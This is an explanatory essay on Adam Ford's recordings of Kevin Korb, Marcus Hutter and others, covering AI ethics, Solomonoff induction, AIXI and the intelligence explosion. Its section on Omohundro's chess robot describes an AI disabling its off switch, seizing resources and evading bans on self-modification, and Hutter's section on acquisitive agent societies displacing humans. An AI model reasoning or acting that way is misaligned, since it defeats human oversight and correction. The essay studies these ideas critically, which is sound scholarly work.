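# Adam Ford's interviews with Marcus Hutter, Kevin Korb and other Australian researchers on artificial general intelligence

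## Adam Ford's recordings and the ideas needed to follow them

Adam Ford is a futurist in Melbourne, Australia, who has organised conferences and filmed interviews about the future of technology since about 2010. Much of that work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and perform well across the full range of tasks. The researchers he has recorded in Australia include Kevin Korb of Monash University and Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Korb spoke in 2010 about building an ethical AI. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, and his arguments in particular require some probability theory and a little theory of computation to follow.

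### Ford's conferences and his archive

Ford has a master's degree in information technology from RMIT University in Melbourne and works as a data architect and analyst. The Lifeboat Foundation, in *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future* (2022), also called him a "grass roots journalist". In September 2010 he organised an Australian Singularity Summit. The name refers to the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit, ran the main summits. Binh Nguyen, then a doctoral student at La Trobe University, spoke at Ford's event about evolving AI in simulated bodies that grow steadily more human. In *2010 Australian Singularity Summit Talk* (2010), he described the event as the first Singularity Summit outside America.

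The second summit took place at RMIT on 20 and 21 August 2011. In the announcement, *The Future of Technology* (2011), the organisers wrote that the first had drawn over a hundred people, and that on present trends computers would have more powerful "brains" than humans within 25 years. The third summit, on 18 and 19 August 2012, took the centenary of Alan Turing's birth as its theme. Ford signed its announcement, *Singularity Summit* (2012), as the summit's coordinator, and its tone is a little calmer.

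By the following year, according to 33rd Square's *Adam Ford on The Technological Singularity* (2013), he was also a director of Humanity+, an international group that favours using technology to extend human capacities, and the founder and president of its Australian counterpart. His next conference, in late 2013, was called "Science, Technology & the Future", which is also the name of the organisation he founded and still runs. The organisation's Meetup group lists 153 past events, and a forthcoming one is about whether AI might turn out to be more moral than people.

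The best figure for the size of the archive comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Ford filmed in Oxford. In *Adam Ford Interview*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Ford had 506 videos on YouTube and more on Vimeo, "almost all talking to futurists". The post is undated, but 33rd Square gave the total as "over 500" in September 2013, so Hanson's count probably dates from about then and the archive must be larger now.

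Ford's interviews are informal. The American AI researcher Steve Omohundro visited Melbourne in August 2011, hosted by Korb at Monash. Omohundro's *Adam Ford Interviews* (2011) lists four conversations from that July and August: one over Skype, two in the Royal Botanic Gardens and one inside a Faraday cage at the University of Melbourne. In Evolving Thoughts' *Even more videos by Adam Ford* (2014), the philosopher John Wilkins warned viewers that his own set of interviews was "entirely ad hoc and unrehearsed". Remarks made under those conditions are weak evidence of a researcher's considered views, and published papers are a much better guide.

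### Korb, Hutter and the recordings

Korb trained as a philosopher of science and received his doctorate from Indiana University in 1992. Around the time of Ford's first summits, he was a Reader (a rank just below full professor) in information technology at Monash. His research covered Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilistic dependence), methods for discovering causes from data, and computer simulations of evolution. He co-wrote *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* and *Evolving Ethics*, both published in 2010. His present post is harder to establish than Hutter's, but the AGI Society (2017) still listed him at Monash in April of that year.

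Hutter took his first degree and doctorate in physics in Munich, then qualified in computer science there. From 2000 he worked on the theory of general intelligence at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and later at ANU. He moved to the AI company DeepMind in 2019. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists his current posts as Senior Staff Researcher at DeepMind in London and Honorary Professor at ANU. It also reports a second textbook on his theory in 2024 and his first book for general readers, *Job-Less Utopia*, in 2026.

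The recordings that bear on the two men's arguments are these:

- 2010: Korb's talk on building an ethical AI. This is a lecture, not an interview.
- August 2012: two talks by Hutter at the Singularity Summit Australia, about an hour each. The programme, *Singularity Summit Australia 2012*, has them as "Universal AI" and "Can an Intelligence Explode?". Hutter, in *Lectures by Marcus Hutter*, files the first under another title, "Foundations of Intelligent Agents", and gives it more than 3,500 views and the second more than 3,000.
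- August 2012: two panels at the same summit. Hutter discussed whether intelligence is computable with the neuroscientist Randal Koene, and the two of them joined the engineer Colin Hales for a session on what physical stuff a mind needs.
- 2012: interviews with Hutter. Hutter, in *Marcus Hutter in the Press*, lists them as "Interviews at STF", presumably Science, Technology & the Future.
- 2017: a panel in Melbourne on the ethics, safety and governance of AI, which Ford posted as *AI in Society*. Hutter sat on it with the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, Joscha Bach and Peter Cheeseman.

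A Meetup page that appears to be the programme for that 2017 evening also lists a talk by Hutter on the future of AI and humanity. The panel accompanied AGI-17, an academic conference. Ford and Korb were its local co-chairs, and Hutter was a keynote speaker and one of the chairs of the whole conference series. Ford therefore worked alongside the people he filmed, which gave him good access to them, but he probably does not question them as an outside reporter would.

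Korb also spoke on "Bayesian Artificial Intelligence" at the 2011 summit. The programme for a later Future Day, an annual event that Ford convenes, listed his talk "Primitive Machine Understanding". According to the abstract on Meetup, AI research is a long way from even a primitive intelligence, let alone a general one. The organisers said they would film the evening, but it is unclear whether they released Korb's part.

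Four more researchers based in Australia spoke or were due to speak at the summits, and for them the evidence is a place on a programme, which does not make them Ford's interviewees:

- David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash, had "AI and Solomonoff Induction" in 2011 and a talk on Turing machines and "recursive Turing tests" in 2012.
- Alan Hájek, whom 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, introduced as a professor of philosophy at ANU, works on the foundations of probability. His 2011 title was "A Plea for the Improbable".
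- Ray Jarvis, a roboticist, was down for robot demonstrations and a talk on AI in the material world in 2011.
- Vic Ciesielski, an associate professor of artificial intelligence, spoke in 2012 on evolutionary art, in which a program breeds images by variation and selection.

Ford's videos cover every part of the 2012 summit, so the talks by Dowe and Ciesielski were presumably among them.

The published pages for Ford's recordings of Korb and Hutter have titles, descriptions and abstracts but no transcripts, although someone transcribed one of the 2012 videos, a short interview with Koene. Hutter's later conversation with the American podcaster Lex Fridman has a full machine transcript, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*. To read the arguments themselves, a reader has to use the papers, chapters and slides, which match the talks fairly closely. For example, Hutter published an article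 called "Can Intelligence Explode?" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in the same year as his summit talk of nearly the same name.

### Agents, rewards and priors

Hutter's theory starts with an agent and an environment interacting in a loop. An agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and can be judged by the results. The environment is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's only task is to maximize the total reward. In chess, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward might be zero until the game ends, then one for a win. In his lecture slides *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, Hutter applies this framework to many tasks, from backgammon to flying a helicopter to passing a Turing test (holding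 a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's).

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. Its value in an environment $\mu$ is the expected sum of rewards, $V^\pi_\mu = E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots]$. The definition puts no condition on where the reward comes from. The agent receives a number through a channel, and the designer is responsible for making that number reflect what they wanted.

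If the agent knew its environment, choosing well would be a matter of calculation: work out where each sequence of actions leads and take the best. In practice it has to learn what sort of world it is in, and the standard tool for that is Bayes' rule. The agent begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. It then multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

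$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H) \cdot P(H)$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the prior probability that it has two heads is 1%. Ten tosses all come up heads. A fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that and a two-headed coin was certain to, so the probability that the coin has two heads rises from 1% to about 91%. If the prior had been one in a million, the same ten tosses would have raised it only to about one in a thousand, so the same evidence can lead to nearly opposite conclusions depending on the prior.

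We can use our experience of coins to argue about which prior is sensible for them. An agent that might be placed in any environment has no such experience, but its designer still has to give it a prior over every environment it might face.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

Hutter's answer, which comes from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is to favour simpler hypotheses. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a universal computer, one that can run any program. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, since a few instructions will print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

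The figure depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one to the other, which can matter a good deal for short strings but hardly matters for long ones.

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A program of length $L$ gets the weight $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Hutter describes the result as a combination of four older ideas: Ockham's preference for simplicity, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts, Bayes's rule for updating, and Turing's universal machine.

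In a simplified example, only two programs reproduce the data 010101. A 5-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 followed by endless ones. Their weights are $2^{-5}$, or 1/32, and $2^{-15}$, or 1/32,768, so the shorter program counts $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the shorter program has 1,024/1,025 of the total, and the predictor gives a probability of about 99.9% that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the weight. If there had been 1,024 different 15-bit programs that all predicted a 1, their combined weight would have equalled the shorter program's, so length greatly reduces a program's influence but doesn't rule it out.

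Dowe's own field, Minimum Message Length, treats the same case differently. The abstract of Dowe's 2011 talk *MML, statistically consistent invariant Bayesian probabilistic inference, database normalisation* traces the method to a 1968 paper by David Boulton and Chris Wallace, with whom Dowe worked closely. The method looks for the single hypothesis that gives the shortest total message, which includes both the statement of the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. In the example, it would select the alternating program and drop the other, whereas Solomonoff's method would still count the remaining tenth of a percent.

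One reason to give short programs more trust is that probabilities must add up to one. There are infinitely many programs, so any scheme must give all but a finite number of them a tiny share. Many weightings besides $2^{-L}$ meet this requirement. A theorem of Solomonoff's gives a stronger reason. If some computable process generates the data, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to a finite total over an infinite future, and the bound on that total grows in proportion to the complexity of the true process. An agent using this prior therefore stops making serious mistakes fairly soon in a simple world, and eventually in any computable one.

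No computer can carry out the full calculation, mainly because it cannot always find out which programs fit the data. The infinite number of programs matters less, since the long ones have so little weight. The only general way to learn what a program prints is to run it, and some programs run for ever without printing anything more. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A 3-bit program might run alongside the other two for a billion steps without printing anything. If it then printed 010101, its weight of 1/8 would be four times that of the 5-bit favourite, and the forecast might reverse. The predictor therefore cannot safely discard the 3-bit program, and it cannot determine how long to wait.

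Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, and the proof is short. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A larger program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The larger program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So the supposed program cannot exist.

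Approximation is still possible. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one as soon as it reproduces the data. The total rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how far it still has to go. AIXI contains Solomonoff's predictor and so has the same problem, which is why Hutter calls it "incomputable, so needs to be approximated in practice".

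Since 2006 Hutter has funded and run a prize for practical compression, now worth €500,000, which rewards compressing a body of text from Wikipedia without losing any characters. His reasoning is that better compression means better prediction, and that acting intelligently depends on predicting well. The combined size of an entry's compressed file and the program that unpacks it sets an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, but there is no general method for showing that an entry has reached the minimum.

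## 2010 to 2011: Kevin Korb on building an ethical AI

In his talk at the 2010 summit, "The Ethics of AI", Korb asked how we can build an ethical AI and whether we can build an AI ethically. The first question is about how the machine will behave, and the second is about whether we would be acting rightly in making it. Korb had already set out the argument in a six-page encyclopedia chapter, *Ethics of AI* (2007), and the talk's abstract follows the chapter's almost word for word.

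### Tools and moral agents

Korb first asks whether AI is possible at all. The order makes sense, because if no machine could ever be intelligent, there would be no ethical AI to build, and the ethics of trying would be ordinary engineering ethics. By "AI" he means "a genuine, autonomous AI". Chess programs, which are not AI in this sense, existed long before 2010 and raised few moral problems.

For those who do think it possible, the argument goes like this:

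1. An ordinary tool is morally neutral, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. Korb takes this from the American gun lobby's slogan, "guns don't kill people, people kill people", and grants only that it "might conceivably" hold for much of technology.
2. A genuinely autonomous AI would choose its own actions, so it would not be a tool in this sense.
3. It would arguably be an artificial moral agent, a machine capable of both ethical and unethical conduct in its own right.
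4. Its makers would therefore have created something that might itself do wrong, and Korb concludes that this raises moral problems "that no other technology can".

This is also why he thinks his two questions are closely related. If engineers knew how to make an AI that reliably behaved well, much of the worry about making one would disappear, but going ahead without that knowledge risks other people's safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes a similar division between AI systems as tools and AI systems as moral subjects.

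### From autonomy to moral agency

The step from autonomy to moral agency is the weakest part of the argument. A guard dog decides for itself whom to bite and can do serious harm, but we don't think it does wrong the way a burglar does, because it can't understand the reasons against biting. We hold the owner responsible. An AI could similarly pursue a goal through situations its makers never foresaw and hurt people without understanding why that matters.

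Whether a capacity for "unethical" conduct would make AI a new kind of technology depends on what the word means. If it means harming people without justification, a dangerous AI can certainly do that, but so can a dog, and people have bred dogs for thousands of years. If it means wrongdoing for which the machine itself deserves blame, AI would be a new kind of technology, but autonomy alone doesn't make a machine deserve blame.

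Korb's best reply probably rests on the word "genuine". An AI with general intelligence could understand a great deal that a dog can't. To negotiate a contract or run a hospital ward, it would have to predict what people resent and regard as a betrayal, so it would have most of the information people use in moral reasoning. It could recognise an act as wrong by human standards and do it anyway. Courts generally hold people responsible when they know the rules and don't care about them, and a machine like that has a fair claim to count as a moral agent too. But moral agency would then depend on understanding as well as autonomy, and Korb would need to say how much understanding is enough.

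Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who also works at Monash, argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) that a machine could offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment the father will probably live another decade in reduced health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this foolish, although he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage repayments. Anyone could do that calculation for the borrower, but Adam has to make the decision about his father himself and can't pass the responsibility to the app. Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it.

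The example is persuasive about Adam but less so about Korb's machine, because Adam's app advises on somebody else's dilemma, whereas an autonomous AI would face its own. Sparrow's point about a life history is harder to answer, though it is not obvious that a machine could never acquire one.

If the machine can't bear responsibility, people have to, and it may be difficult to say which people. We can usually trace a brake failure to somebody's decision about the design or the testing, but an autonomous system might do something that nobody chose or predicted. Its makers could still be responsible for releasing a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it off the lead. Korb could therefore keep most of his conclusion about the makers without claiming that the machine is a moral agent. He would only have to give up the claim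 that no other technology raises such a problem.

Blame also has the practical purpose of stopping people from repeating an offence. Mazreku's *Overview of Computational Ethics* (2022), a bachelor's thesis from Munich, includes the suggestion that we don't need to blame machines, because we can alter them so that they don't reoffend. That works only if the machine lets us alter it.

### Evolving Ethics

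Korb also studied ethics by computer simulation. He collected this work with Steven Mascaro, Ann Nicholson and Owen Woodberry in *Evolving Ethics*, which covers the evolution of altruism, ageing, rape and abortion. *Suicide as an evolutionary stable strategy* (2001), an earlier report by Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson, justifies using simulation on the grounds that philosophers have had to work on ethics from the armchair because nobody can run the social experiments.

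The authors needed a number to measure, and they took it from act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences for everyone. Mazreku gives their formula for the value of an action $a$:

$$v(a) = \sum_i \sum_j u_i(o_j)\, p(o_j \mid a)$$

Here $p(o_j \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $o_j$, and $u_i(o_j)$ is how good or bad that outcome is for individual $i$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old agent's death during a famine lowers its own utility by 20 units and gives each of five young neighbours a 50% chance of gaining 10. The total is $-20 + 5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = +5$, so the death counts as good. It would count as bad with only three neighbours, because the total would be $-5$.

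The simulation of altruistic suicide takes place on a grid of cells that contain food and agents. Each agent has an age, a health score and inherited rules that turn what it observes into an action. It can eat, move, rest or reproduce, and eating raises its health. Offspring inherit the rules with occasional mutations, so rules that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. The experimenters then added suicide as an action, available at least when food was scarce and the agent was old. In some runs, they also reduced the food supply with regular droughts.

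Suicide persisted in these conditions. Mascaro and his co-authors call it an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative can't displace it. The deaths left more food for the other agents, whose average health and chances of reproducing improved. The model normally puts offspring close to their parents, so many of the agents that benefited were probably relatives with the same rules. That would explain how a rule that kills its carrier can survive.

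To judge whether an act is good on balance, the authors ran equal numbers of simulations with it switched on and off, then compared the health of the two populations. Lasquety-Reyes (2023) reports in *Computer Simulations of Ethics* that they found suicide could be ethical in some extreme cases of food shortage. This result concerns health scores on a grid and is no guide to suicide among people. Mazreku notes that the authors designed the circumstances so that suicide would bring a benefit. Sterner, reviewing the book in *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics* (2012), also faults it for leaving out the extensive real-world evidence on suicide and its other topics.

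Researchers disagree about how much a simulation of this kind can establish. Korb and his co-authors regard it as a source of knowledge equivalent to an experiment on human subjects. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, argues that simulations are not experiments, since an experimenter intervenes in a system and observes how it reacts. Beisbart seems to be right about this case, because Korb's team intervened in a program, and whether a human society would react in the same way depends on assumptions that can't be tested by running the program. Simulation is still a good way to find out what a set of assumptions implies, which is often hard to see by thought alone.

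The utilities are also assumptions. In the simulation of rape, the programmers set the victim's loss at 70 health units, and Lasquety-Reyes asks why not 100 or 150. Changing other settings can reverse a verdict. In simulated droughts, abortion made the population worse off when a child needed 20 units of care after birth, and better off when it needed 150 or 300. The authors tell people who find their models too simple to "go forth and simulate better!"

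The suicide result is partly encouraging for Korb's question about how to build an ethical AI, because it shows that selection among simple rules can produce conduct that helps others without anyone programming it in. But the agents don't know they are helping anyone, so self-sacrificing behaviour is poor evidence of moral agency. Selection also favours whatever leaves the most offspring, whether or not it is good. In some of the book's runs, rape became the fitter way to reproduce even though it left the population worse off. An engineer who bred AI systems for performance would face the same problem, because good conduct would survive only where it improved performance.

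### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro, Korb's guest in 2011, was more pessimistic about what a machine would do by default. He lists "the basic AI drives" and "compassionate intelligence" among the subjects of Ford's Faraday cage interview on 24 August. He makes the argument in his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and in a short 2008 talk, for which he approved a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

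Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It has a reason to acquire extra computers and energy, including from people who need them, because these would help it play more and better. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because its future self would stop pursuing chess if somebody gave it a different one. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and says that although nobody programmed them in, they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

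Some made-up figures show how hard this might be to counteract. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, and disabling the switch would take time in which it could have won five games. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected 900 wins, and disabling it gives 995. A designer could make the robot leave the switch alone by adding a penalty of more than 95 wins for disabling it. But if the robot expected to win a million more games, disabling the switch would gain it 99,995 wins, and a penalty of 100 would not change its choice.

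Omohundro expects an AI to pursue a goal this consistently because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one journey after another and never be better off. A system able to improve itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. This seems right, but consistency doesn't determine what the agent values or how far ahead it looks. A chess robot that cared only about the present game would gain little from seizing a power station. To resist being switched off, it would also need to know that it has an off switch, and ordinary chess programs don't know that.

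*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, dismissed the whole idea and took Omohundro to be talking about AI that already existed. Omohundro partly invited that reading by including every system discussed at the 2008 conference. But he limited the claim to systems that had become "sufficiently powerful", and the argument is strong for a capable agent with long-term goals.

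Omohundro's argument changes the question of how to build an ethical AI. Korb distinguishes moral, immoral and amoral AI. If Omohundro is right, an amoral machine is dangerous by default, even if its job is harmless. He expects his robot, which has no malice and no moral views, to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Such a machine could do great harm without being a moral agent, so designers have to deal with its conduct whether or not philosophers ever settle what moral agency requires.

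Korb and Brumley (2015) remark in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* that "ethical decision making is more rational than selfish decision making". If that held for every agent, more intelligent machines would tend to be more ethical. However, the remark is an aside in a paper that doesn't otherwise discuss ethics, and they don't argue for it. It is plausible for people, because they depend on one another's goodwill, but a machine powerful enough to do without our goodwill would lack that reason to behave well.

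Omohundro's argument also undermines the idea that we can correct a machine after it misbehaves. He expects a capable system to treat any barrier to its plans as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, for example, it might build another machine to do the forbidden work. The designers would therefore need to get its goals right before it became powerful enough to resist them. Omohundro recommends building in human values from the start. Somebody then has to decide how much each kind of harm counts, as *Evolving Ethics* did when it settled on 70 units.

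## 2012: Marcus Hutter on AIXI and the intelligence explosion

Ford's 2012 recordings of Hutter include an interview called "The Singularity & Prediction" and the two summit talks, one introducing AIXI and the other asking whether an intelligence can explode. The interview's page refers viewers to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), which sets out the arguments in full. The paper responds to a 2010 article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. Hutter agreed with nearly all of the article, but thought Chalmers had avoided the problem of defining intelligence, which leaves it unclear what would explode. Hutter's own definition is closely tied to AIXI.

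### How AIXI chooses an action

33rd Square's *Marcus Hutter On Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a post built around one of Ford's videos, quotes Hutter's short description of AIXI: "it has a planning component, and it has a learning component". The learning component builds a model of the world from experience, and the planning component uses the model to decide what to do. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts both into one line:

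$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $k$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step of the agent's lifetime. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum does the learning. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the world, and $U$ is the universal computer that runs it. The sum covers every program that would answer the agent's actions with a given series of observations and rewards, weighted by its length $\ell(q)$ as in Solomonoff induction.
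- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs do the planning. A chess program assumes that it will make its best move, that its opponent will make the reply that hurts it most, and so on to the end of the game. AIXI also assumes that it will choose its own best action at each step, but it averages over the world's possible replies according to their weights.
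- The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action with the highest resulting total.

Suppose only two worlds are possible. World 1 has a 3-bit program and so a weight of 1/8, and world 2 has a 5-bit program and so a weight of 1/32. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns 1 in world 1 and nothing in world 2, while action B earns 0.5 in both. With one step to go, A has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ and B has 0.5, so the agent picks A. If it has more steps left and A earns nothing, that rules out world 1. All the weight moves to world 2, where B earns more, so the agent switches to B.

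Looking further ahead can also make the agent experiment. If the program for world 1 is now one bit longer than the program for world 2, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. With one step left, A is worth 1/3 and the agent prefers B. With three steps left, trying A first reveals which world the agent is in. It can then earn 1 a step in world 1 or 0.5 a step in world 2, an average of 2/3. The total is $1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 \approx 1.67$, whereas choosing B every time gives 1.5. The agent doesn't need curiosity programmed in, because the planning part of the formula already includes the value of finding out.

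AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of our world. Hutter imagines putting it into a humanoid robot, and says the robot would run out of battery without a teacher to guide it at first. AIXI is incomputable, and the program that existed in 2012 was a much weaker approximation. It had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The 33rd Square post is therefore mistaken in crediting Hutter with "a working form" of AGI.

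### A score for intelligence, and its ceiling

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg was Hutter's colleague at IDSIA. Their universal intelligence measure turns the definition into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's score counts its expected reward in every environment in $E$ and gives more weight to simpler environments.

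Legg and Hutter check the measure against some simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher, since it does a little better than chance in almost every environment. A program that also remembers its last two moves scores higher still, because it can learn that alternating between "up" and "down" earns rewards.

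The score measures good judgement, which doesn't always lead to success. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player always says yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice given what the player knew, and averaging over many worlds is meant to reward such choices.

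The measure is a weighted average that can't exceed 1, because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because the definition uses programs none of which is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin tosses can therefore start with at most one of them, so the chances of tossing each program add up to at most 1.

AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, because the measure sums expected rewards weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that same sum. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent is therefore only as strong as the case for the measure. *Universal Intelligence* bases part of that case on Occam's razor, the preference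 for simple hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

AIXI gets the best score possible for an agent that isn't told which world it is in, but an agent that is told can score higher. In the original two-world example with a single step, always choosing A scores $1/8 = 0.125$ and always choosing B scores about 0.078, so AIXI chooses A and scores 0.125. An agent told in advance which world it was in would choose A in world 1 and B in world 2, and would score about 0.141.

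### Good's argument and the speed of thought

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. If people built a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than we could, because designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine could then design one better still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

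This shows that each machine might improve on the one before, but not by how much. If the gains were 1 unit, then a half, then a quarter, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed 2 units.

Hutter finds the speed-based version of the intelligence explosion the most compelling. Solomonoff published the idea in 1985, and Hutter quotes a summary of it by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, then once AIs do the research on those same computers, it doubles every two years of the AIs' own time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the process before it reaches infinity, but today's computers are so far from those limits that the world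 would be unrecognisable by then.

The series describes an explosion of speed, which Hutter argues need not be an explosion of intelligence. If an agent and its environment both run twice as fast, the agent makes the same decisions. If only the agent speeds up, it gets more time to think between observations, which should improve its decisions, but there is probably a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. Hutter also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a similar objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

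Extra time wouldn't help the dog, but a human-level mind could use it to learn mathematics or write better software. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. Hutter's measure can't reflect this advantage directly, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment waits as long as necessary for the next action, which real competitors wouldn't do. Hutter grants that many algorithms give better answers with more computing power, and that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. The distinction is sound in theory, but more speed will add some intelligence to any machine that can still gain from further thought.

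### Inside and outside an accelerating society

Hutter pictures the explosion as a society of software agents, perhaps beginning with scanned human minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power is used to create more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for bigger groups to make better decisions.

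People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually the activity might look like noise, partly because efficiently compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside feels it and nobody outside can recognise it.

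That seems too sceptical. People can measure what a process does without being able to follow it, and if a society cured every disease or dismantled the Moon, outsiders would have little doubt that something very capable was responsible. Hutter's own account of the physical effects supports this objection. Outsiders could watch from a safe distance if the society made better computers from a fixed amount of matter. But if it kept turning more matter into computers, they would have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, for as long as there was somewhere to go.

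In *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson judged Hutter's paper the best of the thirteen published responses to Chalmers "besides mine", but doubted this part of it. He argued that farmers outside the industrial cities found the cities harder and harder to understand, but there was no sharp point at which they stopped understanding them. Industry also left most farmland alone for many of its own doubling times, so a new machine economy might leave the old one alone too. The weakness of this reply is that the new economy's doubling times could be very short. Hutter's paper cites Hanson's own estimate that such an economy could double every month or even every week. A hundred doublings would then take about eight years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one, so the people outside would not be left alone for long.

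Hutter also expects the agents to compete. Those that want computing resources will tend to get them and spread, until most agents compete for resources and refrain from hostility only when it wouldn't benefit them. Omohundro reached a similar conclusion by considering how a single chess robot would reason. Hutter's argument assumes less about each agent, since selection would favour the acquisitive ones even if most of the original population had no such drive. But it requires many agents that vary and compete, and Hutter allows that a tightly controlled society, or a single mind, could turn out quite differently.

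Copying would also change how the society values its members. Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, and Hutter argues that we value life partly because it is expensive to replace. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him can do the same research for free. Someone with a backup from yesterday might take up dangerous sports, since they would lose only a day in an accident. Hutter also suggests that it "may be ethically acceptable" to freeze, modify or even kill AIs that are abundant or have backups.

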